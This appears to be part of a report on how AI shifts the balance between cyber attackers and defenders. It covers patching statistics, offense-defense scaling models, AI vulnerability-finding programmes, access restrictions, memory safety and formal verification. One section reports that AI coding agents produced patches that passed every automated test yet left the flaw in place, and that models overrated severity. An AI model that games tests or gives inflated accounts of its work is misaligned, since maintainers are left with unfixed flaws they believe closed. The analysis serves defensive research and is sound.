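But most attackers, like the intruder at Capita, never try to break the cipher. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of real breaches, found that 31% started with software flaws. Another 13% started with stolen credentials, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports similar figures for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Of these, 32% began with an exploit, 11% with voice phishing (deceiving somebody over the phone) and 6% with phishing emails.

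In all of these cases, the encryption can work perfectly and still not help. Mandiant also saw attackers steal session cookies and access tokens, which are data that prove to an online service that a user has already logged in. A thief who presents one may not have to pass the login checks.

Even encryption software can have ordinary flaws. Russell and colleagues also mention Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. The bug did not involve any weakness in the cipher itself. The cryptographic claim is therefore true of ciphers but gives little reason to expect defenders to win overall. The article's other reason for optimism, more reliable low-level software, is better because it concerns the flaws that attackers use.

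The cipher is still a useful example of a lasting defensive advantage, because the defender pulls further ahead as both sides put in more effort. Finding software flaws may or may not work the same way.

### What happens when both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. Many earlier definitions assumed that only the ratio between the two mattered, so doubling both sides' budgets would change nothing. The paper gives the example of a wall along a border. An invader can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the entire border is much more than twice as good. A defender can therefore gain from a general increase in spending even when the attacker's spending keeps pace.

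Their model of software flaws has the same structure. Let *N* be the number of flaws in the defender's systems, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's effort, with one unit of effort producing one expected discovery. "The defender" here means everybody with an interest in patching the software. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed, and the expected number of these is

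*E*[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, and the fraction is the share of all flaws the defender has not found. The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain.

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so nearly every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day. More searching by both sides then gives the attacker more zero-days. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little from looking for flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones, and his argument holds in the model when both sides search little. But the number of flaws is finite, so once both sides find most of them, few remain that only the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this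 pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Better AI tools act like an increase in both sides' effort, so by this reasoning they should help attackers before they help defenders. But Garfinkel and Dafoe also point out that if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They thought the long-term effect would decisively favour defence if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

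### An illustration with 100 flaws

In the formula, attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders have found it. An example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share *x* of them. Then 100*x*(1 − *x*) flaws are known only to the attackers. Now suppose that 30% of the flaws defenders find stay unpatched. Attackers can also use any of these that they have found themselves, so the number of usable flaws rises to 100*x*(1 − 0.7*x*). If attackers can also turn every published patch into an exploit, they can use all the unpatched flaws that defenders found, and the total becomes 100*x*(1 − *x*) + 30*x*.

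| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | Usable flaws if 30% stay unpatched | Usable flaws if 30% stay unpatched and every patch reveals its flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 50% | 25 | 33 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 33 | 36 |

If defenders patch perfectly, the number of usable flaws falls from 25 to 9 as discovery improves from 50% to 90%. If they leave 30% unpatched, the number stays at about 33, and they lose most of their advantage at high discovery rates.

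Incomplete patching also raises the level of discovery beyond which further improvement helps defenders. If *u* is the unpatched share, attackers have the most usable flaws when *x* = 1/(2(1 − *u*)), leaving aside what they learn from patches. That is 50% with perfect patching and about 71% when *u* is 30%. If *u* is half or more, every improvement in discovery helps attackers, up to the last flaw. With *u* at 30%, even if both sides found exactly the same 90 flaws, 27 would still be usable.

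The example leaves out a lot. It treats all flaws as equally serious, although many are useless to an attacker, and it omits stolen passwords and deceived employees. It also omits timing, so it can't show who finds a flaw first. If an attacker needs only one flaw, having 9 instead of 25 may make little difference to him, though it matters more when he needs to combine several. The example also includes no new code, while real programmers add some every day and increasingly have AI write it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round as well. They suspected that several rounds would not change the basic pattern, but they had not studied this in depth.

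Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that both sides search equally well. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the scaling result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If attackers find 90% of the flaws in an old product and its maker independently finds 10%, then 81% of the flaws are known only to attackers. If the maker has gone out of business, that figure rises to 90%.

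### How fast attackers exploit and defenders patch

CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, which organisations have most reason to patch quickly. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

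The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of the vulnerable instances in Qualys's 2025 data were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. Abbasi also gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure, which looks inconsistent with Verizon's 43 days. The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, whereas Verizon measures the time until an organisation has patched the flaw everywhere, and a company that patches its first hundred laptops in a week can still take two months to reach the last server.

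These shares can replace the invented 30% in the example. If each side finds 90% of the flaws, attackers have about 37 usable ones with 35% unpatched, and about 16 with 9% unpatched. The comparison is rough, because Qualys's records concern flaws already under attack, and organisations probably patch less urgent ones more slowly. Still, it suggests that defenders gain from better discovery once most machines are patched, and that the weeks before then are dangerous.

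Attackers often exploit flaws before a patch is available. Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit fell to −7 days in 2025, meaning that attackers were, on average, using a flaw a week before its patch came out. Even an organisation that installs such a patch within an hour of its release has to rely on other safeguards until then. However, a few zero-days that attackers used in secret for months can pull the mean down a long way, and the calculation leaves out flaws that nobody exploited.

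Most flaws belong to that unexploited group. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 serious new vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024 and 7 in 2022. The 2025 figure is about 0.8% of those disclosed. A 43-day delay is therefore harmless for the great majority of flaws but disastrous for a few, and defenders can't reliably tell in advance which are which. AI could make this worse by raising the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Attackers have probably ignored most flaws partly because writing a working exploit took scarce skill, which AI agents increasingly provide.

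These figures show defenders' position before the most capable models arrived, and none of them measures the effect of the 2026 models. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Defenders had already fallen behind because of the volume of vulnerabilities. Abbasi reports that the number of vulnerable instances linked to CISA's catalogue grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them than ever, but the backlog still grew. Verizon suggested that the data may show a kind of "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process in which people have to review and approve each change. Qualys sells products that automate this work, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a lack of effort doesn't easily explain the growing backlog.

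AI is now adding to the number of vulnerabilities being found and fixed. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 570 or so in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September. Schneier calls this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. That seems right for computers that install the update the same night. But if a company takes six weeks to install September's update, attackers might use the list of fixes in the meantime to find weaknesses in its systems.

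### The transition and the long run

Several security specialists expect AI to benefit attackers first and defenders later. Schneier expects more danger in the short term, then an "endgame" in which AI helps programmers write much more secure software. Miessler expected attackers to have the advantage for three to five years, and for much longer against less advanced security teams. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, and emphasises detection.

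Each of these relies on a different mechanism (finding nearly all the flaws, writing better code, knowing one's own network, noticing intruders), and any of them could fail without affecting the others. They should therefore not be counted as separate confirmations of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Nobody has long-run data yet.

The hopeful forecast can also distract people from the next few years. Secure software in 2035 won't help a company that goes bankrupt after a ransomware attack in 2027. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, the company that tested Astra, accepts that AI may one day audit every line of code and patch flaws faster than attackers can use them. But he argues that AI is currently scaling offence faster than defence.

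Others doubt that there is a general answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defensive AI tools may shift the balance unpredictably, because a tool that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. This is reasonable advice for choosing research projects, but it helps less with decisions such as whether to release a powerful model widely, which depend partly on whether attackers or defenders would benefit first.

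The disagreement about the long run is largely about whether patching can speed up as much as the discovery of vulnerabilities has. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, suggest that customers might use AI to write and install their own patches without waiting for the software's maker. They note drawbacks, including incorrect patches and unclear liability, and describe all their forecasts as speculation.

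The answer will probably differ between systems. For a browser that updates itself overnight, AI could start to help defenders more than attackers fairly soon. That may never happen for a factory controller that nobody can patch, and the best its owner can do is keep attackers from reaching it.

Schneier expects the number of vulnerabilities that companies report to keep rising as AI gets better at finding them, then to fall as the flaws run out. If monthly counts are still climbing several years from now, the most likely explanation is that programmers and their AI tools are adding flaws about as fast as anyone removes them. In that case, the supply of flaws is not finite in the way Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires, and defenders may never gain their long-run advantage.

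## Can AI find and repair software flaws before attackers use them?

AI systems can now find serious flaws that people have overlooked for years, and they can often write a repair within an hour. But as far as anyone knows, most of the flaws that AI companies have reported in open-source software (freely available code that many other programs depend on) remain unpatched. People still have to check the reports, approve the repairs and install them, and AI has sped up these steps much less.

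### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A recent flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers run, shows that systems can remain vulnerable after a repair is released. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) traces the flaw to version 4.4, released in 2016. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and the company said that Claude had written a working attack to demonstrate it. Kernel developers released a repair that changed four lines of code in mid-October 2026, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through a feature that the attack used, and he had already noticed scans that seemed to be looking for them.

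The standard automated method for finding flaws is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Language models can also read the code and reason about where it would fail, or set up the fuzzing themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to build a fuzzing laboratory for one well-known program. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, estimates that this would have taken one of the company's specialists two to three weeks.

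The next step is to reproduce the flaw, usually by creating an input that triggers it, and AI agents do this well too. Another step is to remove duplicate reports of the same flaw, which Trail of Bits considers the easiest step to automate. Judging severity is harder, because models tend to rate everything as critical without guidance and the correct rating depends on how people use the program.

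A model can then draft a patch, check that the input that triggered the flaw no longer does, and run the project's tests. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the program, still has to decide whether to accept the patch. Whoever found the flaw usually keeps the details private in the meantime. By convention, they publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

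Installing patches involves even more people. Many companies run old versions of a program, so someone has to adapt the patch to each version, a task called backporting. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat calls this "the real work" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, has tried to shorten the wait by letting paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Those customers take on the risk that a patch is wrong.

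### DARPA's two competitions

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has twice tested whether machines can do the technical part of this work alone. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, fully autonomous systems had to find, exploit and patch flaws in simplified programs on a purpose-built platform. The leading systems relied on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which works out what input would take a program down a given path, according to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026). *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that the machines exploited only 20 of the 87 vulnerable programs. The contest showed that a machine could find and repair flaws without help, at least in programs written for the contest.

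The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source projects and gave teams access to language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The organisers hid 63 flaws in the scored projects, most of them written for the contest so that no model could have seen them in training. Teams earned up to six points for a correct patch and up to two for an input that triggered a flaw, while inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score.

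Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches.

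DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" was any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw existed or a correct verdict on someone else's report, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That overstates the cost of using a single system, because seven teams were duplicating one another's work, but it is closer to what a buyer would want to know.

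The contest was also easier than it looks. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63 flaws under good laboratory conditions. Language models helped most where random inputs rarely get deep into a program, for instance when it accepts only well-formed PDF files. Much of the difference between the teams came from whether their systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, whose system largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

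All seven teams published their systems, but the systems depended on competition infrastructure that no longer exists. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and used it to find ten new bugs, three of them serious. DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software, and the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

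### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A common objection to automated repair is that a model may hide a problem without fixing it, and the contest provides the best evidence on this. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. They ran every patch through automatic tests, then had two experts examine those that passed. Of the patches that passed, 20 of 53 from Claude Code were wrong (38%), as were 26 of 57 from a simpler agent taken from the winning team's system (46%).

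Some patches stopped the crash where it appeared but left the cause in place. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent would often just limit the number of repetitions. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Other patches introduced new bugs. A wrong patch can be worse than none, because the maintainers close the report while attackers can study the published change and look for another way to trigger the flaw.

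The two top-scoring teams had lower error rates, at 16% and 21%. The more accurate systems generally tested each patch against several triggering inputs, fuzzed the program again afterwards, or had a model criticise the patch. One team made no errors, though Zhang and colleagues suspect this is partly because of which flaws it patched. The two coding agents used a model from early 2025, so current models may well make fewer mistakes. People write incomplete patches too, so a fair comparison with AI would need their error rate on the same flaws.

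Automatic tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but few programs have one. For most software, a person who knows the program still has to read the patch. The contest's organisers therefore checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026).

### What the AI companies have found and fixed

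The clearest reported case of defenders finding a flaw before attackers could use it comes from Google. In July 2025, Google said its threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into phones and browsers. It said its flaw-finding agent, Big Sleep, then located the flaw in time for a repair. Only Google has given this account. In August, it announced the first 20 flaws Big Sleep had found in open-source software, which human experts had checked before reporting. Another Google agent, CodeMender, writes repairs. By October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, each reviewed by Google's researchers before submission.

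OpenAI introduced a similar agent, Aardvark, in October 2025 and later renamed it Codex Security. By June 2026 it had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and OpenAI's software had classified over 500,000 as fixed. These are by far the largest repair counts any company reports, but they are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say how many of the flaws were dangerous, and an automatic check can pass a bad patch, as the coding agents' results show.

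OpenAI's wider programme for defenders, Daybreak, began in May 2026. One part of it, Patch the Planet, pays security engineers, mainly from Trail of Bits, to check the models' findings and write patches with the maintainers. The running totals in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* list 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. The engineers had written patches for 679 of these, and maintainers had accepted 472, or 23% of the reported issues. These totals also come from the people doing the work, but many of the accepted patches are public, so outsiders can look at them.

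Anthropic went further and withheld its model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected partners such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had repaired in total, but Mozilla fixed the ones it found in Firefox.

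Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and has published much more about the results. The table combines the company's May figures with the November counts from Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May figures at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
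| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the November findings and confirmed 94% as real. But 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without that check. The models also overrate severity. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious, and they agreed with that rating for only 62%.

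Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were still within the 90-day window, it had probably missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has since weakened. More than five months later, even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of that batch. The share of real flaws still open is lower than 61%, because some of the remaining reports must be false alarms or bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much lower.

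Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches and thought Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The dashboard's total is nearly three times as high, possibly because the ledger withholds most details until a flaw's disclosure window closes.

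VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding, and doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. This criticism is weaker, because attackers exploit well under 1% of all catalogued flaws, so a rate of about 0.5% looks fairly ordinary. A flaw that defenders repaired in time would also count as unexploited.

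### The burden on maintainers

Many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the year's new code. AI lets anyone send maintainers a plausible report of a flaw in minutes, and they may need hours to find out that it is wrong. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

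Careful companies can also add to maintainers' workload. In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects that VulnCheck says leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, while nine were still waiting. That is far below a 94% confirmation rate, partly because the outside firms count a bug as real even if it lies outside what the project tries to protect against, whereas a maintainer may reject it for that reason. Curl is only one project, and people had already searched it heavily, but its maintainers decide what to fix.

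Sending maintainers finished work is the best answer to the objection. When Trail of Bits privately reported eight issues to aiohttp, a Python networking library, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Another maintainer in Patch the Planet said the patches needed only minor changes. Projects can also publish a threat model defining what counts as a vulnerability, which greatly reduced false alarms for one cryptography library. These methods work, but the first needs skilled engineers, and there are far more projects than Trail of Bits can help.

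Companies can patch their own code more quickly. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said they were fast mainly because they didn't have to rely on volunteers or go through coordinated disclosure.

Delaying fixes has become riskier because different people now find the same flaws independently, so an attacker probably can too. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, according to VulnCheck. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, have repeatedly seen a second researcher find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

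### Who should get the tools first?

An AI system that can demonstrate a flaw has already done much of an attacker's work. In October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, and the model reproduced 1,700 bugs and wrote 948 working exploits that turned an ordinary user account into full control of the machine, at a cost of about $1.2 million. OpenAI said it was reporting the bugs and submitting patches, starting with the worst, but a criminal group with the same model could have kept the exploits for its own use.

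Repairing a flaw can also alert attackers to it before a patch is released, because open-source developers often discuss or commit the fix in public first. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn these clues into working exploits, so keeping a flaw's details private protects users less than before (summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Google has reported at least one criminal or state operation in which an agent turned a newly released patch into an attack without human help.

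The main argument for giving defenders access first is that a head start lets them repair some flaws before attackers can find them just as easily. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview to security researchers because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

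This head start is short. If open-weight models trail the best ones by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, a head start that began in April 2026 would run out between August and November. Mozilla could use that time well, because it can repair Firefox and send the update to its users. The open-source projects that Anthropic scanned had 629 known patches after nearly seven months. Early access therefore helps most when the recipients can finish and distribute repairs. A programme that only finds flaws may use up most of its head start before anyone is safer.

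The case against restricting the model is that few organisations get to use it. Glasswing's founding partners were mostly very large American companies, which already had some of the best security teams. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, but that still leaves out nearly every hospital, town council and small software firm. Repairs by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protect these organisations indirectly. But those repairs don't cover software that a small firm wrote for itself, and the firm can't use the restricted model to search it for flaws.

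The AI companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. A partner may be a large customer, a refused applicant may be a competitor, and a researcher who wants to test the company's claims may need its permission to use the model. Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, the restriction gave defenders little extra time and was mostly good publicity for Anthropic. The AISI tests from April suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models at carrying out attacks, which is a related but different skill.

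OpenAI has said that advanced defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". It lets approved defenders use its ordinary models with fewer restrictions, and reserves its most permissive models for people who pass stricter checks and accept monitoring. Opening access to more defenders also lets more impostors try to get in, and OpenAI still decides who qualifies.

Some restriction on access seems justified for a model well ahead of what attackers can get, provided it lasts months and not years. The companies could make it fairer by publishing their criteria and letting an outside body review refusals. They could also make the maintainers of widely used software among the first to get access, and fund engineers to help them, since better tools for finding flaws would mainly give volunteers more to fix.

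## Can computer systems be made harder to break into?

Apple fixed 273 flaws in its September 2026 updates, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026). Patching at that rate helps, but an attacker may need only one flaw that the company missed. Other defences work even when nobody knows where the flaws are. Some rule out whole kinds of flaw in advance, and others restrict or expose an intruder who gets in. These defences can make a system much harder to break into, but the strongest ones spread slowly because they require new code, new chips or years of expert work.

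### Memory-safe languages

In languages such as C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that a program touches only the parts of memory it should. A program may write past the end of the space set aside for some data, or keep using memory after giving it back. An attacker can use either mistake to read secrets or take control. Microsoft and Google have traced about 70% of their security problems to such mistakes, according to Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*

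Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes. Rust, for example, suits the same low-level work as C++, but its compiler rejects most programs that misuse memory and adds further checks while the program runs. The best evidence that this helps comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Google (2024) reported that memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, so the share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common.

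Google achieved this mainly by changing how it writes new code. Android now has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory vulnerability, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even five would mean only about 1 per million lines. A bigger problem is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the C and C++ code. That could explain part of a thousandfold difference, though probably not most of it.

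Vander Stoep also reports that Google's engineers spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. So the safer language doesn't seem to slow programmers down, at least at a company with plenty of Rust experience.

Other software may benefit less from memory safety. Meignan--Masson and colleagues used a language model to classify reports about seven database systems and found no decline like Android's between 2015 and 2025. They linked only 92 of 1,448 published vulnerabilities (6.4%) to memory errors. They call their figures estimates, but the contrast with 70% suggests that how much memory safety helps depends heavily on the program.

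### Hardware that checks memory

Rewriting millions of lines of existing code is often too expensive, so chip designers have added protection for programs in older languages. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension gives each 16-byte piece of memory a 4-bit tag, as Tom's Hardware's *First Apple M5 memory exploit discovered using Anthropic AI* explains. Each pointer, which records where some data is, also carries a tag. If the two tags differ, the chip blocks the access and the program usually crashes.

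Four bits allow only 16 tags, so a random guess is right about one time in 16. But each wrong guess can crash the program and alert the defender. The system can also give neighbouring blocks different tags, which reliably stops a program from reading or writing past the end of one block into the next.

Apple built a stricter version into the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Its own attack team tried to revive attacks that spyware makers had used against iPhones, but couldn't get any of them to work, even by substituting new flaws. Apple acknowledges in *Memory Integrity Enforcement* that a few errors can still get through, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block of memory.

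In May 2026 the security company Calif announced that it had got past this protection on a Mac. Its researchers found two flaws on 25 April and by 1 May had a working exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Claude Mythos Preview helped them find the flaws and develop the exploit, but Calif says getting past the new protection took human expertise.

Clubic's *Claude Mythos aide une équipe à casser la protection phare des Mac* (2026) contrasts the five years Apple spent on the protection with the five days it took to bypass it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Apple can repair the two flaws and the protection will still block many other attacks. An intruder would also first need access to the Mac. But Apple designed the protection to make attacks much more expensive, and AI models may be making them cheaper again.

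A more thorough design, called CHERI, replaces each 64-bit pointer with a 128-bit "capability" that also records which stretch of memory the program may use and what it may do there. An extra bit marks the capability as valid, and the chip clears that bit if a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data. A program can create new capabilities only by narrowing ones it already has. Unlike tagging, CHERI doesn't rely on a secret that an attacker could guess.

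*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) estimated that CHERI and some additional protections would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019. The researchers, who worked on security at Microsoft, also wrote exploits that still worked, and said more protection was needed against flaws that make programs reuse freed memory or mistake one type of data for another.

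CHERI is still available only on research hardware, and how much it slows programs is uncertain. Grisenthwaite (2022), of Arm, said the slowdown was generally 0–5%, and more for programs that use many pointers. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured slowdowns of 20–60% on databases, compared with about 10% for memory tagging. Databases use many pointers, and a commercial chip might do better than the prototype they tested.

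Estimates of the programming work needed to adopt CHERI vary too. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes recompiling C and C++ programs with few or no changes. In *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), 15 teams spent a year moving defence software to CHERI. Some code was trivial to move, but the teams struggled with missing tools, old code and programs that depended on other software.

### Proving a kernel correct

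Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program meets a precise specification in every case, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel with roughly 8,700 lines of code. A microkernel is a very small operating-system core that keeps programs apart and controls how they communicate.

The developers wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. In July 2009 they finished proving that the C code can behave only in ways the specification allows (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). This kind of link, called refinement, saves a great deal of later work, because certain further properties of the kernel can be proved about the shorter specification and will hold for the code as well.

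The developers used this method to prove a property called integrity. If the system's state conforms to a policy on which programs may change what, then a request to the kernel can make only the changes that the policy allows the running program to make. A sandbox for an AI agent should have this property, because it holds whatever code the program contains, and the kernel doesn't have to check whether the program is harmless.

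A second theorem shows that *s*′ also conforms to *p*, provided the policy doesn't let separate programs give each other new rights. The same argument therefore applies to every later request.

The developers also proved a form of confidentiality. They compared two runs of the system that differ only in information a program isn't allowed to read. If what the program can observe is the same after both runs, none of that information has reached it.

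### What the proofs leave open

These results depend on assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware has to work as the model predicts. The main proof doesn't cover about 340 lines of low-level Arm code and 1,200 lines of start-up code, which people have checked by hand. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. Somebody also has to configure the system to match the policy.

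The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on blocking these covert channels and proving that the method works.

A specification can also leave out something important. When the developers first analysed seL4's timing, they calculated worst-case delays of around one second. That could be disastrous in a medical implant, but it didn't contradict the correctness proof, because the specification didn't cover timing. They later reduced the calculated delay in responding to an urgent signal to under half a millisecond.

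### The cost of a proof

Klein and colleagues report that the original correctness proof took 20 person-years. The integrity proof took only 7.4 person-months because the team could work from the specification. The confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months. The kernel still runs fast, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a short message, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned code.

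The blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) estimates that seL4 cost under $400 per line, excluding one-off tool costs. That was two to three times the cost of a comparable kernel without a proof. At $400 a line, seL4's 8,700 lines would cost about $3.5 million, and a program of 10 million lines would cost $4 billion, even if large programs were no harder to verify per line. Changes also take a lot of work to verify. After seL4's scheduler, which decides what runs next, was redesigned, proving the new version correct took nine person-months.

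DARPA's HACMS programme, which began in 2012, tried to reduce the work by having engineers verify only the most critical parts and isolate the rest. Its teams rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Little Bird, an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. On Little Bird, seL4 separated the flight controls from less trusted software, such as the camera's. Professional hackers had six weeks and access to the less trusted side, but they couldn't take over the flight controls.

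A failed attack by one team is in some ways weaker evidence than a proof, since another team might have succeeded. The test did include the real hardware and the unverified code, whose correctness is only an assumption in a proof. But the hackers didn't have the AI models of 2026, which could search those parts for flaws much more thoroughly.

### Can AI write the proofs?

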